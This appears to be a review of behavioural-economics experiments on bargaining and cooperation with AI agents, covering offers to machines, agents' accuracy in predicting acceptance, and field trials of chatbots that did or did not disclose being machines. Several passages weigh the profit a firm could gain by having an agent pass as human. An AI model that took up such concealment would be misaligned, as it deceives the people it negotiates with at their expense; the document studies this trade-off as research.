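Across all rounds in groups with both labels, AI-labelled players earned an average of 72.5 pence a round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by Human-labelled players. Part of the gap came from exclusion, since AI-labelled players were in the final deal in 83.5% of rounds and Human-labelled players in 88.2%. But Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to worse terms. When they were included in a deal, AI-labelled players earned 87 pence on average, while Human-labelled players earned just under a pound. AI-labelled players got less even when all three players agreed to the same deal.

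### What people accept from a machine

In *The neural basis of economic decision-making in the ultimatum game* (2003), Sanfey and colleagues found that people accept unfair offers from computers more readily than from other people. If that held for today's agents, c_q would be negative, and a firm could gain by telling people that its agent is a machine.

De Melo and colleagues point out, though, that Sanfey's participants did not know whether the computer was simulating human behaviour or picking offers at random. People are more forgiving of an unfair result that nobody intended. In an earlier experiment by de Melo, participants who learned that the computers acted "intentionally, just like other people" accepted unfair offers from computers as often as from people.

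The 2018 experiments repeated this with agents that supposedly represented someone. A new group of 198 responders received a stingy offer of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. They accepted 50% of these offers when they thought a person had made them and 52% when they thought an agent had, again averaged over the ultimatum and impunity games.

Fu and colleagues also found almost no difference. Among offers below half, people accepted 85.3% of those from a person and 86.0% of those from GPT-5.4 when nobody received the machine's points. But GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 128 of 130 cases, so this experiment shows how people respond to a machine that offers 40% and very little about how they respond to one that offers 25%.

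Neither experiment tested offers in the range where many thresholds probably lie. A person whose threshold fell from 30% to 20%, or rose from 20% to 30%, on learning that she faced a machine would still refuse a 15% offer and accept a 40% offer. Both experiments are also small enough to miss a difference of several percentage points in how often people accept.

Dvorak and colleagues come closest to measuring c_q, because they asked responders for the smallest offer they would accept. Responders wanted an average of 4.12 units out of ten from a person and 4.17 from ChatGPT. The difference is statistically significant but only about 1%, or five cents in a ten-dollar game.

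Both thresholds are probably higher than they would be in live bargaining, because Dvorak used the strategy method, in which responders decide in advance which offers they would accept. This can have a large effect. In a study by de Melo and colleagues, people asked to program their answers into an agent beforehand accepted only 39% of stingy offers, while those who answered directly accepted 62%. It is less clear that the method changed the difference between Dvorak's two thresholds, since responders set both in advance.

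Two other results suggest that people could become tougher on machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) measured what people consider socially appropriate by paying participants for matching the rating most others gave. Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a person. They did not consider it less appropriate for a machine to refuse an offer than for a person, which is mildly encouraging for an agent that turns down low offers. Fu and colleagues describe a repeated ultimatum game in which Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from people, but were less likely to reject an offer from the AI when the split favoured them.

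People give up money when they reject an offer but not when they judge its appropriateness, so the norms may overstate how much they would really give up. Still, the two results agree with each other and with the small rise in Dvorak's thresholds, which makes it hard to assume that people will accept lower offers from a machine, as they did in Sanfey's study.

Some people would rather not bargain with a machine. In an experiment with 480 participants, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) let responders choose between bargaining with a person, a person who had an AI adviser, and an autonomous AI. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, many preferred a human opponent even when that choice cost them money. The payoff formula can't capture this reaction because it only covers what happens once both sides are bargaining. A firm loses whole deals if its suppliers refuse to bargain when they learn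 about the chatbot, although Walmart's suppliers reportedly prefer the chatbot.

Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment closer to Walmart's business. Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers negotiate a wholesale price and a quantity with language models acting as suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people, but the models won higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only offers. Unlike Godazgar's experiment, this one can't separate how people react to a machine from how well the machine bargains.

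### Guilt, insult and expectation

People offer less to machines than to other people but accept similar offers from both, which is odd if they simply care less about fairness with machines. De Melo argues that different emotions govern the two decisions. Proposers may feel guilty about keeping too much, which leads them to offer more, and responders may feel envious when they get too little, which leads them to reject low offers. In the earlier experiment, people felt less guilt towards computers than towards people but just as much envy.

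Sanfey's explanation is that a low offer from a person angers the responder because it is an insult as well as a poor deal, while an offer from a computer with no intentions behind it can't be an insult. This explanation fits a program that picks splits at random, but it doesn't fit if the responder thinks a firm built the program to get as much money out of her as it can.

That may be why recent experiments don't reproduce the discount. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people now see both a cognitive and an emotional component in a machine's offer. A language model that can argue for its price and answer objections looks more deliberate than the computer opponents of 2003. But the older and newer experiments differ in many other ways, so their dates are only one possible reason for the different results.

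People may also offer a machine less because they expect it to accept less. That expectation would have been correct in Dvorak's experiment, where ChatGPT accepted lower offers than people did. Participants also said they found the AI less trustworthy and cared less about equality when it made the decision, so this expectation was probably not the only reason.

Godazgar's ten-round experiment partly tests whether participants offered less to an AI only because they expected it to accept less. If so, the gap in offers should have narrowed after several rounds with "AI" opponents who bargained exactly like people, but it showed no clear change. However, AI-labelled players did settle for less, perhaps because they were seldom offered more, and their opponents may have taken this as proof that low offers work.

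The reason people offer an agent less matters to its owner. If they wrongly expect the agent to accept low offers, it could correct them by refusing. But a person who offers less because she feels no guilt may continue until the refusals leave her worse off.

### Who gets the machine's money?

A person who takes an extra dollar from a machine may not be taking it from another person. Researchers have often left this unclear. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 included no information about where the machine's earnings went.

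They then ran an experiment that varied only the partner and where the money went. About 900 Americans each made 30 choices between two divisions of money, one of which was better for the chooser. Some played a dictator game, in which the partner has no say, and others played a game in which the partner first decides whether to let them choose.

| Who receives the partner's share | Sharing rate |
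|---|---|
| A human partner | 30% |
| An uninvolved participant, through a machine | 24% |
| The machine's programmer | 24% |
| Participants hear nothing about it | 14% |
| The machine keeps it | 13% |
| Nobody | 9% |

People shared less with a machine than with a person, but most of that gap disappeared when they knew a person would receive the machine's earnings. People who were told nothing about who would get the money shared about as little as those who knew the machine kept it. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people who are unsure who benefits assume whatever justifies keeping more for themselves. Telling people only that the other party is a machine could therefore reduce their offers more than also naming the person it works for.

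In bargaining, however, offers seem to rise much less when a person receives the machine's earnings. A third group of Fu's students played GPT-5.4 under a rule that could turn its points into another participant's pay. They offered it 38.3 points, almost exactly what other students offered when its points went to nobody. Godazgar and colleagues told half their groups that an AI player might be an autonomous agent and the other half that it might be acting for a person who had delegated the decisions. Human-labelled players earned 16.0 pence a round more than AI-labelled ones under the first description and 14.8 pence more under the second. The experiment was slightly too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, but it gave little sign that describing the AI as a delegate helped. In Dvorak's experiment the machine's earnings always went to a real participant, and de Melo told his proposers that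 their machine's earnings did too, yet people in both experiments still offered the machine less.

The difference between sharing and bargaining probably comes from the fear of refusal. In von Schenk's dictator game, consideration for the recipient is almost the only reason to give anything away. In an ultimatum game, the proposer has to offer something to avoid refusal, whoever ends up with the money, so the beneficiary's identity affects less of the offer. However, Ozkes and colleagues found that people were more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a human, so the beneficiary may still have some influence.

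Fu's responders, unlike the proposers, behaved quite differently when a person might benefit. They accepted 97.6% of unfair offers from GPT-5.4, up from 86.0%. Fu and colleagues think responders were reluctant to refuse because doing so would now hurt another participant.

Self-interest could also explain these results. Each participant had a one-half chance of being paid from the earnings of an AI agent that had bargained with somebody else. To avoid prompting people to be kind, the experimenters told them only that their own pay might depend on the AI agent's earnings. A student who thought this meant the agent she was facing would have had a selfish reason to accept almost any offer, because her pay could come from either side of the deal. She would have had little reason to offer the agent more, since the total was the same however they split it. This would produce the higher acceptance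 and unchanged offers that Fu and colleagues observed.

The real or pretended beneficiaries in these experiments were other participants or, in the case of von Schenk's programmer, a research budget. Walmart's suppliers, by contrast, know that Walmart benefits when its chatbot gets a discount. People may feel less guilt about taking money from a large company, so the 24% sharing rate is probably too high for a corporate agent.

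### The measured changes in the formula

Suppose people cut their offers to a known machine by 28%, as Godazgar's Human-labelled players did. With the parameters of the earlier worked cases (p = q = 0.4 and the same acceptance curve), an offer of $4 becomes $2.86. The agent accepts 59% of these offers instead of 82%, so its average earnings from the person's offers fall from $3.27 to $1.69. A fully accurate agent can make up the lost $1.58 only by paying less when it proposes, which would require the person's threshold to fall from $4 to $2.42, about 40%.

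A less accurate agent earns more by disclosing only if the threshold falls even further. At α = 0.5, the threshold has to fall by 58%, even if disclosure removes a tenth of the agent's underestimates. If the threshold doesn't move, disclosure has to remove more than half of those underestimates.

Part of this loss comes from the agent refusing low offers. An agent that accepts everything loses $1.14 instead of $1.58, and with α = 1 it needs the threshold to fall by 28%. That is still a large drop, given that Dvorak's responders slightly raised their thresholds.

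A figure from three-player bargaining is only a rough guide to two-player bargaining. A player in Godazgar's game needed only one partner, so they could offer the AI little in order to reach a deal with the Human instead. The proposer in an ultimatum game has no other player to turn to. Showing the two labels side by side also seems to have widened the gap between offers to Humans and offers to AIs. The gap averaged about 0.80 points when a player's two opponents had different labels, but only 0.49 points when Godazgar and colleagues compared groups where both opponents were Human with groups where both were AI.

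The opening offers were also not binding, because players could revise them until the deal closed. In completed two-player deals, players with an AI partner kept 5.37 points and those with a Human partner kept 5.26, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Across all deals, AI-labelled players who were included in a deal earned 12% less than Human-labelled players who were included. If the offer change in the formula were 12% instead of 28%, a fully accurate agent would need the threshold to fall by about 18%.

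The cuts were also smaller in the two-player experiments. The last column of this table applies each percentage cut to the same $4 offer. It shows how far the person's $4 threshold would have to fall before a fully accurate agent gained by disclosing.

| Experiment | Average offer to a person | Average offer to a machine | Offer change | Fall in threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and colleagues | 4.81 of 10 | 4.53 | −6% | 8% |
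| Fu and colleagues | 41.7 of 100 | 38.2 | −8% | 12% |
| de Melo and colleagues | 7.27 of 20 | 6.34 | −13% | 18% |
| Godazgar and colleagues | 3.33 of 12 | 2.39 | −28% | 40% |

Dvorak's experiment allows a better calculation because it has offers and thresholds from the same people in the same game. Its averages give p = 0.481, q = 0.412, c_p = −0.058 and c_q = 0.012. People offer a known machine slightly less and demand very slightly more, so disclosure can benefit the agent only through the accuracy gain. If disclosure removes 10% of underestimates, it benefits only an agent whose α is below 0.33. If the agent accepts every offer, the cut-off rises to 0.48.

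An agent with α = 0.9 would lose 36 cents of the $9.67 it would otherwise earn over two ten-dollar games by disclosing. This is under 4%, much less than one would expect from Godazgar's 28% cut, but it would add up for a firm that closes thousands of deals.

The cut-off depends on the assumed accuracy gain even more than Ana's did. If disclosure removes only 5% of underestimates, the agent should never disclose. If it removes 30%, the cut-off rises to 0.77. Because c_q is so close to zero, the choice depends mainly on whether the accuracy gain outweighs the loss from smaller offers. Dvorak's experiment did not measure that gain.

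The gain may not come automatically, because the thresholds people set for ChatGPT varied more than those they set for a person (standard deviations of 1.62 and 1.46 units). An agent that knows only the average threshold would tend to misjudge individuals by more once they know it is a machine. Disclosure would improve the agent's accuracy only if it also brought in enough information about each person to make up for the wider spread.

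## How well can an agent judge what a person will accept?

Whether a real agent gains by disclosing that it is a machine depends on which side of an accuracy cut-off it falls. That in turn depends on how it estimates people's thresholds for accepting an offer and how often those estimates are wrong.

The crudest method is to make everyone the same offer. An agent with records of past games works out how often people accepted each offer, multiplies that rate by what it would keep, and chooses the offer with the highest product. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, describes estimating the probability of acceptance as a popular way to model an opponent. Some agents also estimate the other side's deadline, which can show whether stalling would work. But average acceptance rates don't distinguish a stubborn supplier from an easy-going one, so a better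 agent also learns from how each person responds.

### Learning from a refusal

Suppose an agent plays the ultimatum game several times with the same person, splitting $10 each time. Based on past records, the agent thinks her threshold, the lowest offer she will accept, is probably $3 but could be $2 or $4. It offers $3 and she refuses. If people never made mistakes, her threshold would have to be $4. But people do, so suppose that one time in ten they do the opposite of what their threshold implies.

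Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each threshold by the chance that someone with that threshold would refuse $3. The products are 0.025, 0.05 and 0.225, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each by 0.30 gives the new probabilities.

| Threshold | Before the offer | Chance of refusing $3 | After a refusal | After an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 25% | 10% | 8% | 32% |
| $3 | 50% | 10% | 17% | 64% |
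| $4 | 25% | 90% | 75% | 4% |

After a refusal, the agent should offer $4 next time. After an acceptance, it should stay at $3, which now earns it $6.10 on average, while offering $4 earns $5.40. The acceptance doesn't help it choose between $2 and $3, because people with either threshold would usually have accepted $3.

An agent that expected to play only once should have offered $4, which earns $5.40 on average, compared with $4.90 for an offer of $3. But people with any of the three thresholds accept $4 equally often, so the agent would have learned nothing from the answer. Offering $3 instead earns it 50 cents less in the first game but about 49 cents more in each later one. To learn about a person, an agent therefore has to risk some refusals, which lower its α.

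### Learning from what people say

Most real negotiations cover several issues, so an agent also needs to know which ones the other side cares about. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), the agent keeps a list of possible preferences and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after each offer from the other side, on the assumption that negotiators ask for a lot at first and concede over time. A language model adds evidence from what the other side writes. The method could go wrong with a supplier who opens by insisting on something she doesn't want, so that she can trade it away later.

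In *Grumpy & Pinocchio*, Mell and Gratch (2017) built simpler agents that relied on what people said they preferred. Each of 196 Americans divided four kinds of goods, such as gold bars and shipments of bananas, with an agent that introduced itself as an artificial intelligence named Brad. The agent started with all 24 possible rankings of the goods and crossed out those that contradicted the person's statements, so "I like spices best" left six. It then assumed that the remaining ranking most profitable for itself was correct. Even a correct ranking doesn't reveal a person's threshold, because someone who prefers spices to iron may have a high or low minimum for the whole deal.

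People also say things they don't mean. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 Chinese students played a game much like the prisoner's dilemma for six rounds with each of five agents, and could chat before every choice. Eight language models then predicted the students' choices. Given one round in which a student cooperated and one in which a student defected, predictions based on past choices ranked the two correctly 80% of the time. Adding the conversations did not detectably improve the predictions.

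Almost all the students' stated intentions were promises to cooperate, and they broke 28% of those promises. When the models were given the current round's chat, their accuracy rose from 76% to 95% in rounds where students kept their word, but fell from 65% to 17% in rounds where they broke it. The models did much better with a record that paired each earlier statement with what the student did next. When students announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game, they followed through 40% of the time. The models predicted 69% with the chat and 40% once they also had the record. A procurement agent could keep a similar record of how often a supplier's "final offer" was final.

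### How often are the predictions right?

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides the evidence closest to α. It tests how well language models predict people's answers to offers. The data include 1,788 decisions from a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round, and 1,182 from haggling over the price of a good. The people played against language models with names such as Alice and were not told that their opponents were models, which fits the definition of α.

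Each model used the game so far to estimate the probability that the person would accept the current offer. In both games, every model's predictions had a correlation below 0.5 with people's decisions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the price negotiations, only three of the 120 pairs of models tested included a model that reached 0.4. As a rough guide, if people accept half of all offers and a model predicts acceptance half the time, a correlation of 0.45 means the model is right about 72% of the time.

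That doesn't amount to an α of 0.72. An agent that offers the least it thinks a person will accept makes most of its offers close to the threshold, where predictions are hardest. It will also tend to pick offers whose chances of acceptance it has overestimated. Correlation also ignores constant errors. A model that overstated every chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points would have the same correlation as one that didn't, but an agent relying on it would get far more refusals.

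Shapira and colleagues compared the base version of each model with an "aligned" version, which its developers had trained further to give answers people approve of. Among the pairs that passed their quality checks, the base version predicted people better in 75 of 79 comparisons in the bargaining game and 25 of 26 in the price negotiations. Aligned models were more often the better predictors in the first round, but they lost this lead once the players had a history. Shapira and colleagues think aligned models predict how people ought to behave and so miss things like retaliation and bluffing. Since firms usually deploy aligned models, their chatbots may predict people less accurately in a long negotiation than the base models would.

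These were all open-weight models, the largest with about 72 billion parameters, and they had no practice on the games. The best current models might do better, and so might a model that a firm trained on thousands of its own negotiations. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann (2026) in which GPT-5 predicted people's choices in three games from the messages they exchanged beforehand. GPT-5 was more accurate on average than human forecasters, but much less accurate for people who defected than for people who cooperated. If it had the same weakness in bargaining, it would miss refusals, and missed refusals are the errors that lower α.

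Walmart's chatbot closed deals with 68% of suppliers, but this doesn't mean that α was 0.68. Some of the other talks probably failed because no deal would have suited both sides, and a chatbot can also raise its closing rate simply by conceding more.

### A good estimate or a generous offer?

An agent's estimates are well calibrated if people accept 70% of the offers that it estimates have a 70% chance of acceptance, and likewise for every other percentage. Such an agent can decide how much risk of refusal is worth taking. A generous agent can have just as high an α without knowing how likely people are to accept its offers.

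The difference is large when estimates are poor. In the simulated negotiations of *Mind or Message?* (2026), agents misjudged the worst deal their partner would accept by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale, which would be $2.29 in a ten-dollar game. The partners were simulations, so people might be easier or harder to read. Suppose an agent's estimates of the least Ana will accept, which is $4, follow a bell curve centered on $4 and miss by $2.29 on average. If the agent offers its estimate, its α is 0.5. If it adds $3.68 to every estimate, up to a maximum offer of $10, its α rises to 0.9, although it knows no more about Ana.

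The first agent earns $3.00 a game under the payoff formula, and the second earns $5.40. Both earn about $1.90 once the calculation includes what each agent actually pays Ana. The agent could earn about $2.20 by choosing the best amount to add, and about $3.50 if its errors were half as large.

An agent could also save money by adding more when it is unsure and less when it is confident, but only if it knows when it is likely to be wrong. The agents in *Mind or Message?* did not know this. When they named their partner's top priority, their stated confidence averaged 0.537 when they were right and 0.520 when they were wrong.

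### More refusals and more money

An agent that gets many refusals may still be bargaining well. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value of between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. If one player valued blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both could gain by trading blue for green. Players took turns proposing swaps, nine in all, and earned the increase in the value of their chips.

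Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. Each Bayesian agent started with every possible set of values for the other players. After each acceptance or refusal, it ruled out the sets that didn't fit. It then proposed the swap with the highest expected gain, which is its own profit multiplied by the probability that someone would accept.

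Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% of the largest possible total surplus, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved 54–69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42–45%. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the others in their group often refused. GPT-4o gave away more chips than it asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of it usually accepted. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips and got more refusals than the language models did.

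GPT-4o would look like a better judge of its partners than the Bayesian agents if measured by α, which counts only refusals, even though the Bayesian agents earned more. A refusal did much less harm here than in the ultimatum game, because it used up one of nine turns and helped the Bayesian agents make better proposals later.

This doesn't show that a Bayesian agent would do well against people, because Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups. The surplus figures are also group totals, which don't rise when one player merely gains at another's expense. The Bayesian groups probably succeeded partly because their agents accepted any swap that gained them anything. An agent that expected people to do the same would assume that the smallest gain they'd accept was close to zero. If someone then refused a profitable swap, the agent would permanently rule out that person's true values, because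 its rule made no allowance for pride or mistakes.

Agents can also know what the other side wants and make little use of it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave some language-model negotiators information about their partner's preferences and tracked their beliefs during the talks. By the midpoint, these agents scored above roughly 0.7 on a measure of belief accuracy, but they still mostly made small adjustments to existing offers instead of looking for concessions to trade. Inferring the partner's preferences more accurately would do little to raise such an agent's earnings.

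### Do people reveal more to a known machine?

The accuracy gain ε that Cimpeanu and Stewart assume is plausible if people speak more freely to software because it won't think less of them. But people might instead say less, since what they tell it could end up in a database that the buyer consults next year.

Mell and Gratch tested two versions of Brad that answered direct questions about their own preferences and two that revealed a preference only after the person had revealed one. People sent the more secretive versions more statements about what they themselves wanted. This shows that an agent's way of bargaining can get people to reveal more, but it doesn't show that people reveal more to a machine, because Brad introduced itself as an AI to everyone. Despite the extra information, more of the talks with the secretive versions ran out of time, and both sides earned fewer points on average.

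Some of what people tell an agent is also false. In *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality* (Jahan and Mell, 2024), 258 people negotiated on the same software platform. For 64 of them, Jahan and Mell recorded whether the person lied about their preferences or about having another deal available. Those who had lied rated themselves as less truthful afterwards, so they evidently knew they had lied. An agent like Brad, which treats everything it is told as true, would use such lies in its estimates.

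People may also be less reliable with machines than with each other. Zhang and colleagues note that people break about a quarter of their promises in experimental games, but broke more than half of their agreements to cooperate with language models in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The games were different, so the comparison is loose.

Refusals can mislead an agent as well. In the ten-dollar example, someone with a threshold of $3 could refuse $3 once to make the agent raise its next offer to $4. She loses $3 now and gains an extra $1 in each later game, so the bluff is worthwhile if she expects more than three later games. People can do this to a human negotiator too, but a supplier who knows that software records every refusal and adjusts its next offer has more reason to try. If enough suppliers did, disclosure would make their refusals less informative and ε could be negative.

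Even if people were equally open with a known machine, an agent might not notice that they treated it differently. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their five agents a different personality. Students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable agent and 54.5% with the extraverted one. The models were given the conversations and earlier choices, but predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. An agent that had learned about thresholds from people who took it for a human might be just as slow to adjust once people were told it was a machine.

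None of these experiments measures ε. Mell and Gratch told everyone that they faced a machine, and the bargaining data of Shapira and colleagues come from people who were not told. An experiment could measure ε by having the same agent talk to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one of them that it was a machine. After the conversation, each person would privately name the smallest share she would accept, knowing that the computer would enforce her answer. The agent would record its estimate before seeing that answer. If its estimate was too low for 40% of the uninformed group and 36% of the informed group, ε would be 1 − 0.36/0.40, or 0.1.

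Such an experiment would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If ε were 0.3, about 240 per group would be enough. The researchers would also have to record how far the agent overestimated people in each group, because an agent that simply raised all its estimates after disclosure would appear to have a positive ε without having learned anything. They would also need to let the agent practise beforehand on people who knew it was a machine. Otherwise, they would be measuring its unfamiliarity with how such people behave.

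## Does hiding the machine pay in experiments and in sales?

To test whether a machine does better when people don't know what it is, researchers can have the same machine deal with two groups, tell only one group that it is a machine, and compare the results. They don't need to measure offers, thresholds and accuracy separately.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues studied this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version of the game, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. A machine therefore earns 3 or 4 points more in a round when the person cooperates than when the person defects, so as long as the machine's own conduct stays the same, the person's cooperation rate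 is a good guide to its earnings.

The 698 online workers from the United States and Canada who took part each played at least 50 rounds with one partner. Half were paired with another participant and the rest with S++, a learning program that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The experimenters told some people the truth about their partner and lied to the others, which gave four conditions.

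| Partner | What the participant heard | Participants | Estimated cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | "Human" | 160 | 51% |
| Human | "Human" | 170 | 46% |
| Bot | "Bot" | 188 | 41% |
| Human | "Bot" | 180 | 36% |

The rates in the last column are rough estimates, calculated by assuming that the "bot" label lowered cooperation equally for both kinds of partner. Averaged across both labels, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans, and the "bot" label lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points.

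S++ was better than people at winning cooperation, but only when it passed as human. Its skill raised cooperation by about five points, while disclosing that it was a machine lowered cooperation by about ten. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and efficiency.

The label made no significant difference in the first round. By the second and third rounds, people were less likely to cooperate with a partner they were told was a bot, whatever it had done so far, and the gap lasted through all 50 rounds. An openly declared bot eventually matched a declared human, but only because cooperation between humans declined as the game went on while bots kept theirs steady.

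The bot's own algorithm may explain part of what it lost when people knew it was a bot. S++ has an aspiration level, the payoff it expects from its partner, which starts at the value of mutual cooperation. When it earns less than that level, it lowers the level and becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The level fell further against people who knew they were playing a bot, so a program that kept trying to cooperate for longer might have lost less by disclosing what it was. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because people also cooperated less with humans they took for bots.

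Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human. These people behaved just like those who hadn't been told. In Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*, Talal Rahwan, one of the senior researchers, says that whatever the algorithm did, "people just stuck to their prejudice." Virginia Dignum, who was not involved in the study, wanted to see the trade-off tested in other settings.

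A machine can't ask permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people would have to accept in advance a general policy of letting machines do so. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, which reduces prejudice and gets the orchestra better players. The comparison suits their game better than it suits bargaining. In the game, people who cooperated more with the bots also tended to earn more, so concealment may have helped both sides. When two parties split a fixed sum, concealment can increase the agent's share only by reducing the person's, unless it rescues a deal that would otherwise have failed. A supplier who understood this would have little reason to agree to the policy.

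### Sales calls

The largest penalty for disclosure comes from an experiment at a financial services company. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or from human workers, some proficient and others inexperienced. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), the chatbot groups differed in when customers learned that the caller was a machine: at the start of the call, after the conversation, after the purchase, or never.

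The hidden chatbots sold as much as the proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they would be talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%, to about the level of an inexperienced worker. To make up the loss, the company would have to earn almost five times as much on each sale.

This is far larger than the loss of under 4% that Dvorak's offers and thresholds imply for an accurate agent. One reason may be that responders in the ultimatum game give up money when they reject an offer, whereas customers who reject a sales call lose little and save time. If most of the buyers thought the product was only just worth having, even a mild dislike of machines would be enough to put them off. The calls were also highly structured, so the chatbot presumably could not offer a wary customer a better price.

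Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The same chatbot had matched proficient workers when customers didn't know, so these judgements had little to do with its competence.

The calls were also much shorter after disclosure. This matters for the accuracy gain (ε) because an agent that learns from conversation has less to learn from a short call. What people do tell it may also be less reliable. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. Neither result measures ε, but both make a negative value more plausible.

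Sales fell less when the chatbot disclosed itself later. A chatbot that reveals itself after the customer has paid is no more honest during the sale than one that never does, so this version counts as concealment in the payoff formula. Disclosure between the conversation and the purchase is a compromise. The customer can still refuse, but she has already judged the chatbot by its pitch. She and the firm may disagree about whether this is transparent, since she may have spent ten minutes discussing her finances before learning that she was talking to a machine.

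A more recent experiment found a smaller loss. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers for YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, the probability that a driver responded fell by about 11%. This figure and Luo's 79.7% measure different things, since responding is a much smaller commitment than buying a financial product. The drivers also had a better reason to stay on the line, because the call might bring them paid work.

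Xu and colleagues also made the chatbot sound more human by adding interjections and filler words. This raised the response probability by more than 5.6% and the share of drivers who intended to accept an order by more than 10.1%, and it made conversations about a quarter longer. The changes still helped when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine, so a firm can use them to offset some of the loss from disclosure. Drivers also revealed more to the chatbot with the human mannerisms, so a procurement agent that used them might learn more about a supplier.

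The policy brief *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), from Universidade Católica Portuguesa, gives similar advice. It attributes lost sales to "speciesism", a preference for humans over machines, and recommends disclosing the machine before the conversation begins and using humour, emojis and personalisation to keep the customer's trust. Late disclosure also reduces the loss, but the customer then makes up her mind about the product without knowing she is talking to a machine.

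The evidence is mixed on whether the problem will fade as people get used to AI. Luo and colleagues found that customers with experience of AI reacted less badly. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, nearly half the participants had already used ChatGPT, and their reactions to it were no milder than those of the other participants.

A firm can't learn from these results what would happen with today's language models on the phone. Luo's chatbots predate them, and Xu's probably do too, since the manuscript number dates from 2022. Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a field experiment, *Justification for AI Use*, in which an agent built on a language model would call 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half would hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI was calling, such as that it could offer them an earlier appointment. The registration lists no results,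 and the design compares two introductions rather than concealment with disclosure. The extra sentence resembles the message that failed to help S++, except that it mentions a concrete benefit to the customer.

A disclosed chatbot could still be profitable even if disclosure cut sales as much as Luo found. INFORMS puts the marginal cost of a chatbot at almost zero, so one that sells no more than an inexperienced worker could still be the cheaper choice. Disclosure already makes money for a firm like Walmart, whose chatbot handles contracts that nobody negotiated before, so concealment would have to add enough profit to cover the risk of being caught.

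### The fair machine

Wang's experiment with Chinese students gives the best reason to doubt that hiding the machine is necessary. Before each of ten prisoner's dilemmas, a student and a partner sent each other two messages. Students got a new partner every round, so nobody could cooperate in the hope that the same partner would cooperate later. The machine partners ran on GPT-4 with one of three personas. Cooperative agents tried to help the student, selfish agents tried only to raise their own score, and fair agents considered both players' interests but gave slightly more weight to their own.

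The experiment included 1,152 students, 144 in each version. Those who knew they were playing fair machines cooperated about as often as students who played each other. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from chance. Students cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative machines and about one standard deviation less with selfish ones.

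Students' expectations of one another may explain why the agents that always cooperated did worse than the fair ones. Wang and colleagues paid students for correctly guessing how often others in their group had cooperated. Among those who played the always-cooperative agents, some expected others to return the cooperation and some expected them to exploit it. Students who played the fair agents expected more cooperation from one another than students in any other group did, including those who played humans. Only conscience restrains people from exploiting an agent that always cooperates, and de Melo's work suggests that people feel less guilty about taking advantage of a machine.

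Wang and colleagues also plotted students' cooperation against how often their machine partners broke promises, and found that cooperation rose at first, then fell and levelled off at a low rate. The curve combines all three personas, and the fair agents, which broke only some of their promises, are in the middle of it. The peak could therefore mean that students preferred the fair agents for other reasons, such as what they wrote, rather than that an occasional betrayal earns an agent respect.

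Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational. To test the effect of broken promises, an experimenter would have to randomize when a single fair agent breaks its promises. Until someone runs that experiment, a firm would be unwise to program its negotiator to cheat occasionally to gain goodwill.

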